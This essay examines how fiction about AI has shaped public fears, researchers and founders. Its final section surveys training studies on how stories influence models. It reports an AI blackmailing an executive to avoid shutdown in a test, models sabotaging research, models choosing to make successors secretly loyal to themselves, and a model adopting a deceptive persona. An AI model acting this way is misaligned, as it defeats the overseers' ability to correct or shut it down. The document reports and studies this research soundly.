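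The dates are less useful for checking the Citrini memo, because it states that it isn't a prediction. If unemployment is 4 per cent in June 2028, Citrini can say it was describing a risk. The memo could have given a probability, which investors need to decide how much to pay for protection. An investor who thinks a 38 per cent fall has a 1 per cent chance should behave very differently from one who thinks it has a 20 per cent chance, but the memo is consistent with both estimates.

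Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the form in a third way in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from the company that made it and causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow that course. They compare the AI to a chess program that is sure to win, though its opponent can't foresee the moves it will use.

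Their story therefore isn't weakened by the low probability of all its steps happening together, because they claim that nearly every path leads to the same end and Sable's is one example. It offers an example to people who can't imagine how a computer program could hurt anyone. But finding an impossible step in Sable's plan wouldn't refute the book, nor is a frighteningly believable plan much reason to accept it, because the claim about the other paths depends on the arguments in the rest of the book.

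## How this fiction has influenced the public, researchers and company founders

Writers and film-makers had been frightening people about machines, and promising them a life of leisure, for about a century before Yudkowsky and Soares invented Sable. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) reviewed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. They pair the hope of a life without work ("ease") with the fear of becoming redundant ("obsolescence"). The robots in *R.U.R.* bring both.

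*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal) then presented a representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK with one sentence about each hope and fear. The percentages in the table are of respondents who had heard of AI, and each hope appears above its matching fear.

| Hope or fear | Had heard this idea | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53 | 29 | 13 | 48 |
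| Obsolescence | 55 | 8 | 51 | 35 |
| Dominance (better weapons) | 30 | 17 | 34 | 42 |
| Uprising | 44 | 7 | 45 | 30 |
| Gratification (a perfect friend) | 16 | 11 | 30 | 18 |
| Alienation | 20 | 8 | 51 | 18 |
| Immortality | 19 | 25 | 21 | 19 |
| Inhumanity | 13 | 8 | 38 | 12 |

Ease and obsolescence were the two best-known ideas. Both involve machines taking over what people do, but people felt very differently about them, partly because of the wording. The sentence about obsolescence said that AI might "replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising". Cave and colleagues had meant it to be mainly about jobs and admit the mistake, so it is unclear how many of the 51 per cent were worried about work and how many about friendship.

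About 62 per cent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" These respondents already felt they had no political say in the technology, whether or not it had taken anyone's job.

The survey provides little evidence of where the fears came from. A quarter of the people who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction, and the only works they named were films and television series. Most of the public has probably never heard of *With Folded Hands* or *Accelerando*. If such stories have affected public opinion, they have mostly done so through film-makers, journalists and engineers who read them.

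Later British surveys also found more worry than hope. In a poll for the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, 39 per cent saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which more than half supported funding retraining by taxing companies that replace workers with AI. According to the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a growing share of people expect AI to do society more harm than good, while a third now use chatbots at least once a month. Old films can't easily explain the growing pessimism, because people had been watching *The Terminator* (1984) for nearly forty years before ChatGPT appeared.

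### Easier to picture the worst

Fiction may affect what people can imagine more than what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

The students easily imagined bad futures. About a third used a film as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another feared that machines would do everything and "we won't be useful anymore", and mentioned *WALL-E*, the 2008 Pixar film in which people drift around a spaceship in reclining chairs while robots wait on them. Descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better healthcare, better schools and more security. Most students didn't take the films as predictions, but thought that milder versions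 of the same problems could happen.

Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people lack stories about good futures with AI, and worry that people who can't picture such a future won't work towards it. But the students might have found disaster easier to describe even if they had never seen a film about robots. George Orwell complained in 1943 that Christian writers had always made hell more vivid than heaven, though they had been writing about both for centuries. Banks wrote a series of novels about a good future, but he had to set most of his heroes' adventures outside it to give them a plot.

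### Which studies can show cause

Brewer, Bingaman and Paintsil (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans who watch more science fiction tend to be more in favour of AI. This is some evidence against blaming Hollywood for the public's fears, but it doesn't show that the films made viewers more favourable, since people who already like gadgets are likely to choose science fiction.

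An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what people see. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students one of two films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief makes friends with his robot carer. The other, about journalists who meet a man claiming to have built a time machine, has no robot. The students who saw *Robot and Frank* came away with a clearer idea of what a humanlike robot is, and still had it two weeks later. Those with a clearer idea also tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to use one.

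Only the first of these results is firm evidence of cause, because the experimenters assigned the films but did not control the students' feelings. They also tested just one gentle film, on a few dozen students. A film about a murderous robot might have made the idea just as clear but the students much less willing.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran a larger experiment on attitudes to armed robots, which they describe in Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of weapons that select targets without a human. Half answered the questions about films first, so that they would have killer robots in mind. This made no significant difference overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their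 opposition was stronger still if the film questions came first.

Young and Carpenter controlled the order of the questions, so they could measure the effect of reminding people of science fiction. The reminder had very little effect on most people and some effect on devoted fans. They couldn't control who had spent years watching science fiction, so the cause of fans' dislike of armed robots is unclear. The films may have turned them against armed robots, or a certain kind of person may both dislike armed robots and enjoy films about them.

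The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate". He and the two political scientists could all be right, because Scharre was describing what officials and campaigners say to each other, and a film can supply their examples without changing public opinion.

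Stories may have more influence on people who have not yet formed an opinion. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an experiment that compared AI-generated, personalised simulations of distant risks with a plain written description. The simulations shifted attitudes on protecting satellites from hackers by 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 70 per cent of those who read the description. The shift was only 0.16 on science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage. The experiment did not test novels or attitudes to AI. But if the pattern holds for fiction, Williamson's readers in 1947 were easier to influence than his readers today, who have seen years of news about AI.

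### What researchers and founders say they read

Yudkowsky has written that as a teenager he came across a passage in *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories, and knew at once how he would spend his life. The passage comes from Vinge's note to the story "Bookworm, Run!", in which he describes extrapolating technology until he had nothing he could write. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, at first to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he had come to think that it would probably be a disaster unless someone first worked out how to make it care about people. He took the problem from Vinge's note, but the note doesn't recommend either course.

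Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called Banks's Culture novels formative, and Musk and Amodei admire them too. Nautilus reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon also admires Banks, that Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* influenced Bill Gates, and that Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* influenced Sergey Brin of Google. These men are probably sincere, but they can't know what they would have built without the books, and many other people read the same novels and went into unrelated work.

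Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you what you research*, warns that stories of direct influence are often apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people like to say he invented it in his fiction. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, did work on an idea from Clarke's fiction, a lift into space, but after six months he had failed to design a pulley for it.

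Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain for *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study, and found that the influence was usually looser than that. Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to work on robots. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made another researcher's team want a cooler interface, but gave them no research ideas. Some used novels to think about the societies their work might lead to, and the models for a life without jobs included the Bloomsbury group, several of whose writers and artists had private incomes. One large research centre had named two common rooms after Asimov and Banks, which a researcher there took as a hint to read them. Dillon points out that a shared set of books can also make people who haven't read them feel like outsiders.

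Engineers and officials sometimes take ideas from fiction, as well as inspiration for their careers. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal says that a US Navy report of about a hundred pages referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, and she finds this "slightly terrifying". Asimov wrote the laws to go wrong in interesting ways so that he would have plots for his stories.

### The author chose the ending

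Yudkowsky also made one of the best-known cases against arguing from stories, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Novelists choose events that make a good novel, so their books aren't a representative sample of what might happen. Someone who judged the English murder rate by Agatha Christie's novels would greatly overestimate it. He adds that a story can mislead even people who reject it. A discussion of AI that begins with why it won't be like *The Terminator* still takes the film as its starting point. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, describes the same problem in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. She says that when the institute started work, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

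A story can show that something is possible, though Yudkowsky is right that it can't show how likely it is. One coherent case refutes the claim that something could never happen. Suppose an engineer says that a machine that faithfully follows a rule to protect people cannot harm them. *With Folded Hands* is a counterexample, even though Williamson made it up, provided that its events are consistent with one another and with the rule. Philosophers use invented cases in the same way, though theirs usually fit into a paragraph, where a contradiction is harder to hide.

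*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues more broadly that fiction lets the public reason about frightening scenarios, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and take seriously some that had sounded far-fetched. This works only if people do the reasoning. A reader absorbed in the plot may just come away more frightened, and investors who sold shares after the Citrini memo didn't have to believe it.

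Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose experiments that simulate a future technology, assign people at random to different versions of it and record what they do. A researcher could, for instance, hire people for a week and put half of them under a headset like Manna's and half under a human manager. This would show how real workers respond to the headset, whereas Brain had to imagine Jacob's response. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge serious doubts about whether the results would carry over to the real technology, and the workers in this example would know that they could leave at the end of the week.

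### Machines that stand for people

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction* (2021) that people take fictional AI too literally. Writers make AI humanlike and independent because a drama needs characters, and they use it as a metaphor for human affairs. In her view, people who treat these stories as forecasts misunderstand the technology and worry about conscious robots, when the actual dangers are companies and governments using AI to score, manipulate and spy on people.

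In *R.U.R.*, the robots revolt after a scientist alters them to be more like people. An audience in 1921, a few years after the Russian Revolution, would easily have recognised them as workers. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, finds that even the singularity has become an "elastic metaphor" for writers such as Stross and Cory Doctorow. The people who present it as a certainty, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, mostly write non-fiction.

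One way to tell how far a story depends on the metaphor is to ask whether its plot would still work if the machine had no human feelings. The revolt in *R.U.R.* would no longer make sense. *With Folded Hands* would still work, because its humanoids have only a directive. So would *Manna*, which is about scoring and surveillance, the dangers Hermann wants people to discuss. Her criticism therefore applies to many famous films but to only some of the fiction about obsolescence. Machine independence is also less fictional than it was in 2021, as the real models that broke into Hugging Face showed.

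### Building the thing in the warning

Stross accuses technology founders of misreading science fiction. His 2023 talk, *We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus*, takes its title from a joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which a company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Stross argues that rich men who grew up on science fiction are now trying to make it real, although its writers were entertainers who wanted to sell stories and often recycled the politics of earlier writers. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar complaint in *Building Worlds Through Better Reading (with Reo Eveleth)*, a 2025 episode of their podcast, where they ask why AI's promoters "always seem to take the wrong lessons" from novels they claim to love.

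The clearest example is Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021 after the metaverse, the virtual world in *Snow Crash*. In Stephenson's novel, companies have taken over most of what the American government used to do, and the hero, who spends much of his time in the virtual world, lives in a storage unit. But the novel may have supplied little more than the name, since Mark Zuckerberg also had a business reason. His company reached its users through phones that Apple and Google controlled, and it wanted a platform of its own.

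Some admired books are not warnings. Banks meant the Culture to be attractive, so a founder who wants to build something like it is partly right about the books, but he leaves out that Banks's utopia has no place for billionaires with colossal influence, as Big Think notes.

Stross is more convincing about what a warning can achieve. To warn people about a machine, a writer has to show it working, and an impressive machine is attractive even when the story ends badly. The horror film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), for example, helped create enthusiasm for virtual reality. Successful warnings are also harder to count, because people rarely announce what they decided not to build.

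Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, suggests that people keep discussing human-level AI partly because it is good for business and partly because science fiction is full of it, though he doesn't analyse fiction itself. He also objects to saying that an AI system "decides" something, because this draws attention away from whoever built or bought the system, such as a landlord whose software turns down a tenant.

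The point about responsibility is a good one, and Brain would have agreed, since he makes clear that the founder of Burger-G kept the money. Rehak is less convincing when he says that all existing AI systems are built for a specific area, because a single model can write software, translate a contract and prove theorems. A claim can also be true even if it is good advertising, and Samuel Butler had no machines to sell when he made this one in 1872.

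### What argument alone did not supply

Fiction has given people names for things they would otherwise have to explain. "Robot" comes from a play, and a student in Budapest can describe a future by naming a film. Good's "intelligence explosion" shows that a name can work without a story, but names taken from fiction also remind people of the plot, as Javorsky discovered.

Fiction writers also have to decide what happens next, which exposes gaps that an essayist can leave alone. Good's condition that the machine be docile takes up half a sentence. Williamson had dealt with the same condition eighteen years earlier, and because he was writing a story, he had to work out what the machines would do when their inventor came back to change the rule. A careful philosopher could have found the problem without the story, and several later did.

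It is harder to see how an argument could have conveyed what a loss would feel like. An economist could show that Wanda Hagstrohm's family has a higher income than before without learning that she thinks nobody needs her. For unemployment, researchers can ask real people. After a textile factory closed in the slump of the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied families in Marienthal, which is part of the Austrian town that began guaranteeing jobs in 2020. The men had all day to get about and walked more slowly, and people borrowed fewer library books although they had more time to read. Jahoda could learn that they had lost more than their wages without relying on fiction.

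Keyes in 1959 had to imagine how a man would feel as he lost the genius he had had for a few weeks, and Chiang in 2000 had to imagine scientists whose field had passed beyond them. Neither writer could interview anyone who had been through it. Mathematicians with 722 manuscripts to read can now say whether Chiang guessed well.

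## How stories about AI affect the AI systems trained on them

Stories reach AI systems more directly than they reach researchers and founders, because companies train the systems on the text itself. In the first stage, called pretraining, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. This collection typically includes old plays, plot summaries of *The Terminator*, news reports about dangerous chatbots and research papers on how an AI might deceive people. In the next stage, post-training, the company teaches the model to behave as a helpful assistant.

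Some researchers suspect that post-training doesn't fully replace what a model learned in pretraining. If a prompt begins "You are an AI", the most likely continuation depends on what AIs do elsewhere in the training text. If they mostly lie and resist being switched off, the model may do the same, even without any hostility towards people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises a related theory, the persona selection model, in which a model learns many characters during pretraining and post-training brings out one of them as the assistant. In situations that post-training didn't cover, the model might act like the AIs in its pretraining text.

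In March 2025, the AI researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, drew attention to the danger in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a small demonstration of how it might work. Researchers trained a model on sentences saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

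A more worrying case involved research papers instead of fiction. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own published experiments. Turner still called the general idea "pretty hypothetical". He noted that models misbehave much as people had predicted online, but the predictions may have been right, or researchers may find only what they look for.

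### Four training mixtures

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text filtered with a list of blocked terms to remove discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and passages of science fiction.

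The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. They based one question on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 plans its successor. In the question, the model has to design the next AI and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 were held out, meaning no documents matched them.

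| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions (%) | Held-out questions (%) | Matched questions after post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 41 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 | 12 |

Choosing at random would produce the misaligned answer 50 per cent of the time, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent is little evidence of misalignment. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that chose only by position would also score 50 per cent. The ordinary model had the strongest tendency to choose by position. Some of the gap between 45 and 31 per cent may therefore come from a small model's confusion. They also had the resources to train each model only once.

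Adding bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices to 51 per cent on the matched questions but had no effect on the held-out ones. The model seems to have learned what AIs do in those particular situations rather than a generally worse character. But when the researchers added bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate on the held-out questions rose to between 60 and 68 per cent.

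The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. The effect also persisted after post-training, in which the researchers taught all four models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Surprisingly, the model given bad examples throughout pretraining then did better than the ordinary one, at 27 per cent against 41. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Models given the bad examples late did not show this improvement, ending at 47 or 48 per cent.

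Most of this concerns writing about AI in general, but the researchers also tested fiction separately. They added kindly machines to out-of-copyright novels, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a steadfast AI companion. They also tried nearly 29,000 new stories about a virtuous invented being. Both sets worked far less well than the short documents about AIs in dangerous situations. Most of a novel is about other characters, scenery and plot, and a loyal AI companion has few chances to seize power. The experiment suggests that a long story is an inefficient way to teach a small model how an AI should behave, but it doesn't show that stories about evil machines are harmless.

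### The blackmail test

Anthropic blamed science fiction more directly, after its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test that the company published in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that the model monitored email at an invented company, where emails showed that an executive called Kyle Johnson was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair. Models from several other companies did much the same.

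Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other parts of the training might have had an unexpected side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools such as an email account. They suggest that when the model faced something unfamiliar, it treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and did what an AI in such a story would do. They think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

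The evidence included a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This shows that the effect of the safety training depended partly on the name. The test doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from, because a model with less restraint might copy a fictional villain or might just choose whatever served its goal.

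They then tried changing the model's default behaviour. Another model wrote clearly fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, none of them designed around blackmail. The stories totalled 14 million tokens, roughly as much text as a hundred novels. Training the model on them before the usual conversations significantly reduced misbehaviour. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

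Kutasov and colleagues wrote roughly 12,000 stories in which characters set healthy boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration explains what they think and feel. Adding these stories to the documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on mental health mattered or whether any stories about kind machines would have worked.

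However, a successful remedy doesn't prove what caused the problem. The researchers had even better results with 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas. These reduced the average rate of misconduct on three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent, but that doesn't show that Claude blackmailed Kyle because its training data contained too little ethical advice.

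### When later training disagrees

In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit lasted through further training by trial and error, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training favours something else. They invented a charter for assigning ships to trade routes and trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about it. They then gave the model 8,192 practical examples in which the choice that obeyed the charter was always the most profitable one. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

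After the researchers changed just 164 of the examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter much as before. A company could therefore train a model on thousands of uplifting stories and get excellent answers about its principles, even though a few badly chosen rewards had already changed its behaviour. The charter was artificial and the models weren't the most advanced, but commercial training often rewards models for finishing a task by whatever means work.

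Stories can change a model's behaviour even if they contain no AI. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave subtly harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user and never with a polite one.

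The characters most like the assistant had the most influence. In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10 per cent. Nobody has shown that published fiction works the same way. If it does, the Terminator may have less influence than the courteous humanoids of *With Folded Hands*, who always ask how they can be of service and are much more like a commercial chatbot.

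### Models compared with fictional machines

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) measured how far current AI models agree with fictional ones. They had a model recall moments from 824 works in which a machine makes an important decision, and turn them into 9,056 questions with alternative answers. Three people judged the answers to 51 questions. Where all three agreed, they found the fictional machine's choice acceptable 21.2 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human judges on 79.4 per cent of answers, and on up to 95.8 per cent when given a written set of rules to apply. An amended version of Asimov's Three Laws was among the rule sets that reached the top score.

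These figures count against the crudest version of the hypothesis, that models approve of whatever machines do in stories. But the fictional score comes from only six works, including *The Terminator*, *R.U.R.* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which isn't fiction. The model also worked from memory and sometimes got the plot wrong. It described Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, as launching nuclear weapons to save the planet, but in the film Skynet launches them to save itself.

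More importantly, the test asked Gemini only to judge actions. A model might condemn HAL for locking an astronaut out of his ship and still act like HAL when prompted to play the role. Sermanet and colleagues also argue that their results cast doubt on the orthogonality thesis, because a generally intelligent model understands that people wouldn't want a paperclip factory to consume them. That is a good reason to doubt plots in which a brilliant machine misunderstands a simple order, but it doesn't affect the thesis, which is about what a mind wants rather than what it understands.

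### What the headlines said

The press mostly blamed science fiction. Ars Technica named it in the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), and IFLScience blamed "science fiction writers". Anthropic had encouraged this, since Kutasov and colleagues mentioned science fiction. But in the broader statement that Ars Technica quotes, the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which also includes journalism, forum arguments and Anthropic's own research papers.

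Silicon Canals was more careful, noting that Anthropic had not isolated novels as the cause or ruled out other explanations. Tice and colleagues had not done so either, since their filter removed fiction and non-fiction together. To isolate the effect of fiction, researchers would have to train one model on everything and another on everything except published stories about AI, then compare how they behave. Even that would not capture how stories influence what people write about AI online. The existing tests are also artificial. Most of Tice and colleagues' questions describe a crisis in a few sentences, and the blackmail test puts emails about an affair and a shutdown in the same inbox, so neither measures how often a model would misbehave in an ordinary office.

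### Should writers write something else?

Ed Finn, the founding director of Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, says in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026) that people have given AI models thousands of frightening bedtime stories in which the machines turn on humanity. He compares this to parents telling their toddlers about every bad decision in history and hardly anything that went right. He uses the term "imagination diet" for what a mind takes in, and argues that models need stories about robots behaving well, as children need stories about people being brave and kind.

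Yet children who hear stories about wrongdoing, such as "Hansel and Gretel", rarely grow up to imitate it. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that this is partly true of AI models as well. Their examples of good behaviour often describe an AI that considers doing wrong and decides against it, and training on these worked much better than removing the subject altogether. A model that has never read about a treacherous machine may not recognise treachery when it has the opportunity to commit it.

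A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article rejects the idea, arguing that machines misbehave in both fiction and reality because "it is simply reasonable to do so from the AI's perspective". Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the machine off. The blackmailing models' written reasoning fits this account, since in some cases it included the argument that a shutdown would prevent the model from serving its assigned goal. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that the models "calculated it as the optimal path".

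The commenter is right that a machine could reach this conclusion without finding it in fiction. But its reasoning starts from a goal and from limits on what is acceptable, and training text can influence both. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why stories that weren't about blackmail made blackmail less common. The same model could have been both reasoning and imitating.

Even if stories do some harm, one writer's decision not to write them would achieve almost nothing. A 100,000-word novel would be less than one three-millionth of the text Tice and colleagues used to train their models. Their artificial documents contained about as much text as 40,000 novels. A famous story has more effect because people summarise it and argue about it for decades, but those summaries and arguments already exist.

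AI companies can do far more. As Transformer explains, they can leave some texts out of the training data, label stories about bad machines so that the model learns to treat them differently, or add better stories of their own, as Anthropic did with stories written by AI. The case for leaving texts out is strongest for technical accounts of how researchers catch misbehaving models, since these could help a model avoid detection. Novels seldom contain information as useful for that purpose.

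If writers gave up warnings, human readers would also lose stories like Williamson's, and the effect on the training set would be tiny. The company could adjust the training set anyway. Writers also have good reasons to portray decent machines, and the students in Budapest could have used some examples. But a cheerful story isn't necessarily a good model for an AI. Banks's Minds are kind, funny and generous, and some of them start a war without asking the people they look after. By contrast, the AI in Anthropic's stories follows a constitution under which it should let people correct it.
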